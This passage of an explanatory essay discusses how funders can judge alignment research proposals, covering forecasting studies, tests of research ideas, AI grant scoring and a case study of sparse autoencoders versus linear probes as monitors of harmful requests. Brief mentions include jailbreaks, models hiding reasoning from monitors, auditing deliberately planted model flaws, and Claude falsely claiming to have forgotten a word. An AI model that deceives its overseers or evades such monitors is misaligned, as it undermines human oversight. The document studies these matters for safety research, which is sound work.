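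### Which of these tasks resemble judging an alignment proposal

Lay people forecast the effects of the vaccination messages fairly well, probably because they could draw on everyday experience. Their judgement is therefore likely to be most useful on the parts of an alignment proposal that concern people:

| Part of the proposal | Nearest task in these studies | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
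| Whether people will use a safety tool, or notice an AI system's mistakes | Forecasting key presses, or replications in social science | Fairly well, because outsiders have relevant experience |
| How strong the pilot results are | Predicting replications with a statement of the evidence | Well, if an independent specialist writes the statement |
| Whether a new training method will work | Scoring medical research ideas | Well for researchers in neighbouring areas, but nobody tested lay people |
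| Whether an unusual idea deserves a chance | Scoring highly novel medical proposals | Partly, because nobody knows which of those proposals were good |

In the second row, participants in the replication study gained eight percentage points from a short statement that they could not have written themselves. A funder could provide something similar by paying a specialist to read an applicant's pilot results and write a paragraph on how strong they are, what else could explain them and what would settle the matter. The applicant's own statement would be less useful, because applicants have an incentive to call moderate evidence strong.

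The same accuracy would be less useful in a field with few successes. About half of the 27 social science findings were real. Suppose 5% of alignment proposals would lead to something important, and a lay reviewer judges both good and bad ones correctly 59% of the time. A favourable verdict then raises the chance that a proposal is important from 5% to only 7%. At 67% accuracy, it rises to about 10%.

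Plausibility may also be a worse guide in alignment than in social science, where distrusting surprising claims helped people identify false findings. A funder looking for a rare breakthrough may need to support some surprising ideas, and a reviewer who relies on plausibility will tend to reject them.

### Who should judge whether the problem matters

Judging whether a problem matters often means forecasting, so funders might turn to superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) distinguishes several claims about them, including that they beat the public, that they beat simple models and that they beat experts. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support another.

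Specialists and outsiders have disagreed sharply about AI risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants exchanged arguments for months, but few changed their minds much.

Each group has a weakness. People who worry about AI are more likely to become specialists in its risks, so some of the specialists' concern may have come before their expertise. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that were resolved within a year or two, which may be poor preparation for a question about 2100.

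Some questions in the same tournament have since been resolved. Specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, superforecasters more so. This is a reason to give specialists more weight on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to favor them on extinction risk, because someone can foresee rapid progress and still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

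For many funders, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because either estimate would make the problem important. With a world population of about eight billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 240 million. The difference matters more to a donor choosing between alignment and, say, pandemic prevention.

Choosing among alignment proposals requires narrower forecasts, such as whether models released in the next two years will hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. A funder could ask both specialists and generalist forecasters questions like this, each with a clear test and a date for settling it, and find out within a few years whose judgement to trust.

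## AI research ideas judged before and after they were carried out

Two linked studies at Stanford University show how much experts' opinions of a research idea can change once someone has tried it. In the first, specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI research that deals with text, scored ideas on paper. In the second, other researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out each of 43 ideas, and a similar group of specialists scored the results. The scores given on paper barely predicted the scores given to the results.

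### Scoring the ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research ideas from people and from a language model. They paid 49 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to each write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as safety, bias or mathematics. For each topic, a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them. An AI model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and in a small test experts could not tell which came from people.

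Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. The proposals written by people averaged about 900 words, and those written by the AI system about 1,200. The UK Alignment Project's short form allowed up to 1,200 words, so the reviewers' task was much like sorting first-round grant applications.

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel (5.6 against 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 10) and probably more exciting. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at only 0.10 with feasibility, even though feasibility scores varied as much as the others. A funder whose reviewers score this way will fund exciting projects with little regard for whether anyone can carry them out.

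The reviewers also agreed very little with each other. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked how often one group could tell the other's top quarter of ideas from its bottom quarter. The groups did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. NeurIPS 2021 reviewers reached 66% on the same measure, perhaps because they were reading finished papers with results.

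### The scores after 100 hours of work

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited experienced researchers, let each choose a topic, and randomly assigned them an idea on it. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, and nearly all the others dropped out for personal reasons. Those who finished carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and wrote short papers about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Then 58 specialists reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI.

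| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse, because with only 43 ideas the final differences could be due to chance.

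The AI ideas' scores probably fell partly because of chance in which ideas people carried out. Across the whole first study, AI ideas led human ones on excitement by 0.6 points, or by 0.9 if a person had picked the best AI ideas. Among the 43 ideas in the second study, their lead was 1.25 points, so it was likely to shrink anyway. This chance difference could explain at most a fifth to a third of the AI ideas' relative loss on excitement.

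The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the comparison is a poor guide to the quality of current models' ideas. It is more useful as a test of how well the reviewers predicted results. Overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out correlated at 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Pooling the two groups gives a correlation of about 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.33. These reviewers may therefore have been as good as typical grant reviewers, whose scores have a validity of about 0.2, but they were probably not much better. Noise in the later scores also pulls the correlation towards zero.

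### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

When reviewers saw only the proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. One scored a project despite writing that its value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". After the experiments were run, almost every review discussed the results. In one project, a method for making a chatbot more empathetic worked little better than asking it to be empathetic.

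Reviewers who saw the results also noticed faults that had been there from the start. They complained that a paper compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, measured success differently from earlier work, or proposed a method that needed too much computing. According to Si and colleagues, reviewers who read only the written ideas had almost entirely overlooked such problems.

The researchers who carried out the ideas found other faults. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another had excited reviewers because it planned to have native speakers of several languages judge the results. The researcher carrying it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted this as a weakness. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Leaving out those six doesn't change the main results.

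A non-specialist can catch some of these problems early by asking whether the data exist, whether the budget covers the most exciting part, and which simple method the new one has to beat. Usually only an experiment can show whether the new method beats the simple one.

### Paying for a pilot first

A funder can pay for a short pilot and decide on the rest of the grant after seeing the results. The Stanford experiment cost about $2,900 per idea, excluding computing. This covered $2,060 in wages, a $600 bonus and about $210 for reviews. The wage was only $20 an hour; at $100 an hour, 100 hours of work would cost $10,000.

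Suppose a funder has shortlisted 20 proposals for grants of $100,000. Four of them would succeed, but nobody can tell which. The funder first pays each team $10,000 for a pilot covering the first tenth of the work. On average, three of the four good projects and four of the other 16 produce promising pilots. The funder then pays each of those seven teams the remaining $90,000.

| | Fund 10 at random | Pilot all 20 | Fund all 20 |
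|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of pilots | None | $200,000 | None |
| Cost of full or remaining grants | $1,000,000 | $630,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $830,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected successes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cost per success | $500,000 | $277,000 | $500,000 |

Pilots save a lot of money here because they are cheap and fairly informative. But if each pilot cost $30,000, and 60% of good projects and 40% of the others passed, each success would cost slightly more than it would without pilots.

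The pilots also eliminate one of the four good projects. Funding all 20 outright costs $1.17 million more than running pilots and produces one more success. A funder that has the money and values a success at more than that should skip the pilots. Some alignment funders may soon be in this position if donations grow faster than the supply of good proposals.

The pass rates in this example are invented, and real ones can't be taken from the Stanford study because its projects were small enough to finish in three months. A pilot for a two-year project tests only the beginning, and promising early results can fade, as a later section describes for one interpretability method. It helps to agree beforehand on what the pilot will compare and what result would justify continuing. Otherwise, the applicant can search the results for something encouraging. To pilot the planted-flaw experiment, a team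 could plant the flaw in one small model, apply one kind of safety training, and compare that model with one that never had the flaw.

Many funders ask applicants to produce preliminary results at their own expense. Trattner and LaRosa argue in *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (2026) that this favours subjects that are already well studied. Someone who wants to study how AI news systems serve a small language may need a year to create the data, while a rival working on English already has results to show. Trattner and LaRosa want funders to pay for the work that comes before a competitive application.

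Some British funders are moving towards smaller first steps. The 2026 *Call for Proposals* from CRANE, a cybersecurity research network, invited small projects that could provide "a credible foundation for future research". UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, plans to review projects more often while they are under way to decide whether to keep funding them, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

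### Predicting which of two ideas will work better

A good enough forecast of an idea's results would make some pilot studies unnecessary. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested people and AI on a simple version of this problem in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Forecasters read about two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and predicted which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores). The ideas and results came from published conference papers.

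One study trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers, and compared it with 25 NLP researchers on 45 newer pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. Even the researchers who turned out to be the best on each topic were right only 60% of the time.

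Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people decided by tossing coins. The experts therefore had little shared insight into which ideas would work.

If forecasts and quality are both normally distributed, the share of pairs a forecaster gets right, p, implies a validity of

sin(π(p − 0.5)).

This is about 0.44 for the trained system and about zero for the experts. The system got only seven more pairs right than the experts did, so some of its advantage may have been luck. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, the system got 77% right.

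A model can do well on such a test if it has already seen the answers. Wen and colleagues ensured that at least one idea in every test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they blocked the search tool from returning anything newer than that date. They also instructed the models summarising the ideas to leave out the results.

The researchers also checked whether the system relied on superficial clues. Authors usually report that their new method beats older ones, so the system could have scored well by picking the newer idea, but it was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make it more likely to pick them. An AI model then suggested hundreds of other possible clues, and the researchers tested 289. When a clue pointed to the wrong idea, the system was still right 68.5% of the time on average, though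 it somewhat favoured complicated and specialised ideas.

The most convincing check used unpublished projects from the Stanford experiment, pairing each idea with the existing method it was meant to beat. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

Wen and colleagues reported that AI models without the special training did no better than guessing. That may be a little unfair to the models, because the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed separately each time would have scored 25%, and GPT-4.1 scored about 52%.

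A follow-up study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models trained for this task could match or beat leading general-purpose ones. It too covered only NLP benchmarks and didn't establish how much such forecasts would help someone choosing which ideas to pursue.

### AI models scoring real grant applications

UKRI has let researchers test AI on its grant applications. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six downloadable models score 2,267 applications from 2023 inside a secure computer system. Google's Gemma 3 27B performed best. The researchers asked it for ten scores per application, changing the wording slightly each time, and averaged them.

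Gemma's scores correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, whose scores correlated at 0.24 with one another. Between 57% and 61% of the time, it would have picked whichever of two applications the reviewers preferred. Its scores correlated at only 0.14 with those of each panel member who assessed the shortlisted applications, while the panel members' scores correlated at 0.38 with one another. But the panel members had all seen the reviewers' scores before giving their own, so their agreement wasn't independent.

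The test probably understates what AI can do. The researchers gave Gemma only two sections of each application, and it is a fairly small model, far weaker than the best ones available when the paper came out. However, they compared its judgments with reviewers' opinions, not with how the research turned out, so a model that matched the reviewers perfectly would also match their mistakes.

The risk of using such scores depends on how many applications the funder rejects. Suppose an AI score correlates at 0.26 with quality, which is how well Gemma's scores matched the reviewers' average. The funder would lose about 32% of the best tenth of applications if it rejected the lower-scoring half, but about 4% if it rejected only the lowest-scoring tenth.

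In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE had used AI to reject half of its proposals before any person read them. After academics protested, CRANE promised to redo the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes a more careful approach at La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, which sends the proposals that AI scores lowest to human experts for a quick check.

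Other funders are even more cautious. The European Research Council forbids reviewers to use AI to assess or summarise a proposal, even on their own computers, but lets them use it to look up the topic (ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026)). UKRI is starting with a trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made.

### Using AI to understand a proposal

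A non-specialist may benefit more from an AI's explanations than from its scores. Current models can explain a proposal at whatever level the reader needs, search for earlier work and list objections. There is little direct evidence on how well this works in grant review. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) used only six proposals. Thelwall and colleagues summarise it as finding that the AI comments weren't good enough to replace reviewers but gave them some useful suggestions.

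Searching for earlier work is a promising use of AI models because an outsider can partly check the results. In the first Stanford study, only 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea wasn't new. An AI model could run that search for every proposal, and the reviewer could open the papers and ask the applicant how the project differs from them. Giving the model whole papers is worthwhile. In a test by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 without special training picked the better idea 53% of the time when given summaries of full papers and 39% when given abstracts, which made it favour older ideas.

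*SAGE* (2026) describes an AI system that breaks a funder's criteria into 228 small points and drafts a judgement on each, linked to evidence in the application, which makes its work easier to check. For instance, a reviewer who couldn't design a comparison model can still confirm that a passage describes one, but may not know whether it is the right comparison.

Reviewers can also use AI as the critic that a grant proposal usually lacks. Goldman thought novices could learn something from whether an expert answers objections, and AI can now produce a page of objections in a minute. Some will be wrong or trivial, and the reviewer may not know which, so the applicant should have a chance to respond. AI can write that response too, so the reviewer will learn more from a conversation than from an email. UKRI plans to use interviews or other in-person checks for some higher-risk awards.

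The funder should tell applicants if it puts their proposals into an AI system, and should use one that keeps them confidential.

### What a well-written proposal is worth now

Applicants have the same AI tools, which could make a clear proposal weaker evidence that an applicant is strong. Suppose that 25% of applicants are strong and that, before AI, 80% of strong applicants and 40% of weak ones wrote clear proposals. An applicant with a clear proposal would then have had a 40% chance of being strong. If AI raises those figures to 95% and 90%, the chance is only 26%.

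The best measurements of AI use in grant proposals come from the United States. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied proposals that two large universities submitted to the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, including rejected ones, and the abstracts of all the grants those agencies publicly announced. It estimated how much of each abstract AI had written or revised by comparing its wording with older abstracts and with AI-rewritten versions of them. AI use rose sharply from 2023. Many abstracts showed almost none, while in another group the estimates clustered around 10% to 15% of sentences.

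When the same researcher used more AI, their proposal tended to be closer to what the agency had recently funded. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points among NSF grants and four among NIH grants. Having AI rewrite old abstracts barely changed their distinctiveness, so style alone doesn't explain the drop.

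At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher. Among funded projects, it was also associated with about 5% more papers in the first year or two, but not with a detectable increase in highly cited papers. At NSF, AI use had no detectable link with either funding or papers.

Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reported this as AI making proposals less original, but Qian and colleagues didn't claim to have shown cause and effect. Researchers may use AI more for routine projects and write the unusual ones themselves. The study also didn't test whether good writing has become a worse sign of ability, though that seems likely. Its results should still worry a funder looking for rare successes, because the proposals that did better at NIH were more conventional and led to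 more papers but not more hits.

AI may also be adding to reviewers' workload. Applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Salmon (2026) notes in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that people partly blame AI for the high numbers, but that tighter budgets have also left researchers competing for fewer opportunities.

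A funder could have AI rewrite every proposal in the same plain style before review, as the first Stanford study did. This would remove most of the advantage of good writing, whether a person or an AI produced it. Si and colleagues had a person check that the rewriting hadn't changed the content of the human proposals. In a grant competition, applicants could check the rewritten versions of their own proposals.

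### Why theoretical alignment work is harder to test

The Stanford studies and the forecasting test all used ideas that someone could try in a few months and score. Si and colleagues left out survey, position and analysis papers because judging them is very subjective, and Wen and colleagues removed papers that weren't based on experiments. MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty would not have qualified.

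A forecasting system for theoretical alignment would need thousands of past ideas and a record of which ones did better, and no such record exists. A pilot is also harder to interpret, because after 100 hours a theorist may have only a definition that doesn't quite work. That could mean the idea has failed, or it could be a normal step towards a better definition.

Benchmarks can mislead in experimental alignment as well. Six of the 43 Stanford projects concerned safety, including some that tried to stop people from tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. A defence can score best on every current benchmark and still fail against a more capable model or a cleverer attacker. The benchmarks test only an early link in the theory of change.

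Theorists can still sometimes offer a small case with a checkable answer. A team that wants to estimate the probability of rare failures could first test its method on a network so small that a computer can try every possible input. The funder could then compare the team's estimate with the true figure, and with an estimate from ordinary random testing that uses the same amount of computation. If the team's method is less accurate than random testing, the team should have a good explanation before it gets a larger grant. Even if the method is more accurate, the funder still won't know whether it works on a large model.

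A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof if the team writes it in a suitable formal language. The funder can then trust that the theorem follows from its definitions, but will still need a specialist to judge whether those definitions describe the failures people worry about.

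## Early results on sparse autoencoders and what followed

An outsider can easily misjudge what early results show about a method. Sparse autoencoders, tools for reading what goes on inside a language model, are a good example. In 2023 and 2024 they produced results that anyone could understand and enjoy. In 2025 they did badly in tests against simpler tools, and Google DeepMind lowered the method's priority. Researchers had been candid about the limits of their work in the early papers, but many readers took those papers as evidence for a claim that nobody had properly tested.

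### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads text, each of its neurons takes a numerical value. These values are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This probably happens because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept by a pattern across many neurons.

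A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover these patterns, which researchers call features. It approximates the neurons' values, x, as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant, each d is the pattern for one feature (scaled to length 1), and each f is how active that feature is. An f can't be negative, and on any given text nearly all of them should be zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

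loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

averaged over a huge number of examples. The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily.

Suppose a model has two neurons, and the dictionary contains features for Arabic script (1, 0), DNA sequences (0, 1) and computer code (0.6, 0.8). The model reads a line of code, and its neurons take the values 3 and 4. The autoencoder can reproduce these values exactly as 5 × code, or as 3 × Arabic plus 4 × DNA. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first description and 0.7 for the second. Training therefore favours "code", which is also the description that makes sense to a person.

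The penalty also makes the reconstruction less faithful. If a feature's true strength is 5, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder assigns it a strength of 5 − λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 is set to zero. A larger λ therefore makes descriptions shorter but less complete.

Researchers do not specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn. After training, people or an AI model name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

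### Why the first results persuaded people

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic turned the values of 512 neurons in a very small language model into 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature was active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Readers could browse the features online, look at the highlighted passages for each one, and judge whether its name fit without knowing the mathematics.

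In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method, with up to 34 million features, to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic's customers were using at the time. One feature was active on bugs in three programming languages but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When the researchers forced it on, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

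Anthropic called this the first detailed look inside a modern, production-grade language model. The software blogger Simon Willison wrote of "big advances" and picked out some "delightful snippets", including a feature for sarcastic praise.

The papers gave good evidence that features were not just an artifact of how the results were presented. A matching Arabic feature appeared in a second model trained from different random starting values. An AI model rated 100 random features and 100 random neurons from Claude for interpretability, and the features scored clearly higher.

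However, the features' names could mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* pointed out that most of the text on which the Golden Gate feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had found that features were less specific when weakly active, but argued that strong activity influences the model's behavior most.

### The claim that mattered for safety

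A safety team needs more than readable features. Bricken and colleagues hoped people could use features to monitor a model and change its behaviour predictably, and Templeton and colleagues hoped to tell reliably whether a model was lying. But simpler tools for these jobs already existed, including the linear probe, which researchers had used since at least 2016. A linear probe takes labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and finds the weighted sum of neuron values that best separates them.

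For a funder, the important claim was that features would detect or change unwanted behaviour better than probes and other simple tools. Templeton and colleagues did not claim this. They wrote that many features seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that they had not shown that any actually were.

The researchers made one comparison between features and probes. In a few cases, they built a probe from the same handful of examples they had used to find a feature. They couldn't interpret these probes, and most of the probes failed to steer Claude as intended. Features therefore have an advantage when examples are scarce. But a company that wants to detect dangerous requests can collect thousands of examples, so the comparison provides little evidence about which method is better for that job. The researchers also left open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

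Demonstrations like the bridge were therefore weak evidence for the claim a funder cared about. Suppose a reviewer gave that claim a 30% chance of being true. If vivid demonstrations were 90% likely when the claim was true and 70% likely when it was false, they should have raised the chance to only 36%. If features were 60% likely to win a fair comparison when the claim was true and 10% likely when it was false, a win would have raised the chance to 72%.

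### Google DeepMind's test

In spring 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on detecting when a user is asking for help with something harmful, which companies need to do. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples, then tried them on 3,850 from different collections. Some of the new harmful requests used unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Some of the harmless ones contained dangerous-looking text but asked only for synonyms of its key words.

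The researchers expected features to do well on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that can use everything.

The opposite happened. The researchers measured how often a detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe did so essentially 100% of the time on familiar examples and 99.9% on unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. Those that combined about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

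Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. A probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction scored four or five percentage points lower on unfamiliar examples than one given the original values.

The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. This test was only part of the reason. DeepMind's Neel Nanda also cited failures on other tasks, known faults in the features, and successes that mostly seemed niche or contrived. He gave these reasons in an exchange that was later reposted by Sam Marks, a researcher who had used the method.

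The result is more credible because it went against the team's interests. Many of the same people had written *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which introduced a better version of the method, and Google DeepMind had listed scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of the team's two main goals.

### Stronger baselines and smaller advantages

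Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They made the tasks harder in ways that ought to favour features, by cutting the number of training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelling some examples, or testing on data unlike the training data.

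When examples were few or one answer was rare, the researchers tested whether having sparse autoencoder features available alongside five ordinary methods improved results. On average, it made no meaningful improvement. With mislabelled or unfamiliar data, they compared the features directly with a standard probe, and the features did worse on average.

A feature's readable name can hide a weakness. One feature picked out English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the same measure DeepMind used, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Outsiders had no reason to assume that other features would work in many languages just because the Golden Gate feature had.

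Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for features on a biology task. Their detector used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the end. When they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their tasks, the result depended heavily on the competition:

| What the researchers compared | Tasks on which features won |
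|---|---|
| Features and ordinary methods, both using only the end of the text | 2.2% |
| Features using the whole text, ordinary methods using only the end | 19.6% |
| Features and ordinary methods, both able to use the whole text | 8.7% |

If the researchers had stopped at 19.6%, they could have reported that features won nine times as often as before. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results misled them at first, then disappeared once they found a strong baseline, meaning a good simple method for comparison. An outsider can ask how much effort went into the baseline, because the comparison isn't fair if researchers spent six months improving their own method and an afternoon on the alternative.

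The two studies were not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. A separate group wrote *AxBench* (2025), which tested whether researchers could make a model bring a given concept into its answers. Even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, as the paper's title states, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than manipulating features.

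That negative result was also an early one, and later work has weakened it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that many features had the wrong names. They renamed features by matching them with the tags people had put on posts in online question-and-answer forums, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. On several forums' topics, features then did about as well as a light form of retraining, though still not as well as prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each test, so their result shows what well-chosen features can do. Someone who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

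### What the tests left out

Marks thought DeepMind had tested the wrong thing. Even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not produce better detectors, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues accepted that this was possible, but still counted the failure against the method because people want to detect harmful intent.

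Building a probe also requires knowing what to look for. In one of Anthropic's 2024 experiments, researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and Claude claimed to have forgotten it. They looked at which features were active just before the answer and found one for internal conflict. When they strengthened it, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. They hadn't expected to find that feature, so they wouldn't have thought to build a probe for it.

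Discovery was also the only use that worked for DeepMind. While building their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the features may have contributed to the probe's excellent score. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other data by studying ordinary probes.

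Marks saw more promise in cases where researchers know what is wrong with a model but lack the data to correct it. Suppose a program that guesses people's professions from their biographies relies on gender, and the training data contains no examples that separate gender from profession. A person can read through the features and switch off those related to gender. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully, but deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks became less confident that the method would work on harder cases, but still thought few other approaches could handle them.

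Auditing research, in which researchers look for a hidden problem that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model, followed a similar pattern. Sparse autoencoder features seemed useful for this, but a simple baseline, searching the training data by meaning, also worked well. An outside auditor may not have the training data, though, and a simple method that works on today's models may not work on later ones.

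### Where the method stands in late 2026

Sparse autoencoders are still an active area of research. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and recommended first trying a well-tuned probe to detect something specific and, to control a model, simple directions in its activity. In one test of getting a model to answer in a chosen language, a simple direction scored 84.5 and one based on autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the two acted on different layers, which may explain some of the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues found the case for autoencoders stronger when researchers want to explore, or to reuse the same learned features for many questions.

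Recent work has also weakened readability as evidence. The survey describes experiments in which autoencoders applied to randomised models, which have learned nothing, got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude had accounted for at least 65%. That figure suggested a fairly faithful reconstruction but, on this evidence, it is a poor guide to whether the features were the right ones.

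Researchers have developed several successors to sparse autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, reduced some of the known faults. Transcoders imitate what part of a model does to its input, so researchers can trace how some features lead to others. Smith and colleagues doubted in 2025 that transcoders would transform the field soon either, but some of the method's critics have found them useful for suggesting explanations that other methods can then test. Google DeepMind gave the method lower priority but did not abandon it, and has published Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of such tools.

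### What an outsider could have asked in 2023

A reviewer didn't need to understand the loss function to ask what the new method had beaten, on which job, who had chosen the job, and who else had got the same result. The two Anthropic papers answered these questions only in part:

| Question | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Templeton and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with which simpler method? | Single neurons | Single neurons, and probes built from a few examples |
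| On which task that someone needs done? | None | None measured, though some demonstrations concerned safety |
| Chosen by whom? | The authors, who said they had picked features that were easy to analyse | The authors, who also sampled features at random |
| Repeated by whom? | Another group independently found readable features | Outsiders could not repeat it on Claude, which is proprietary |

Sparse autoencoders found features that were easier to interpret than single neurons. This was a real scientific result, and other researchers had confirmed that such features exist. Neither finding showed whether autoencoders could do the job a safety funder had in mind. Bricken and colleagues would probably have agreed, since they wrote that they had found no satisfactory way to measure whether an autoencoder was working.

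These answers did not justify refusing a grant in 2023. A funder could have supported the research and required an early comparison with probes before giving more money. The comparison needn't have cost much, because Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels led their study as part of a training programme for alignment researchers.

Who chose the task also matters when critics report results. Probes suit detecting harmful intent, because labelled examples are easy to collect, while autoencoders suit looking for unknown problems. A funder could ask supporters and sceptics to agree on two or three tasks before anyone runs the experiment.

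All of this is easier to see in hindsight. In 2023 nobody knew how well linear probes would do, and their performance surprised the DeepMind team in 2025. Funding the early work may have been a good decision even though the main hope has not come true. The work produced a useful tool for exploration, and testing that tool showed that linear probes, which take little compute, could help monitor models.

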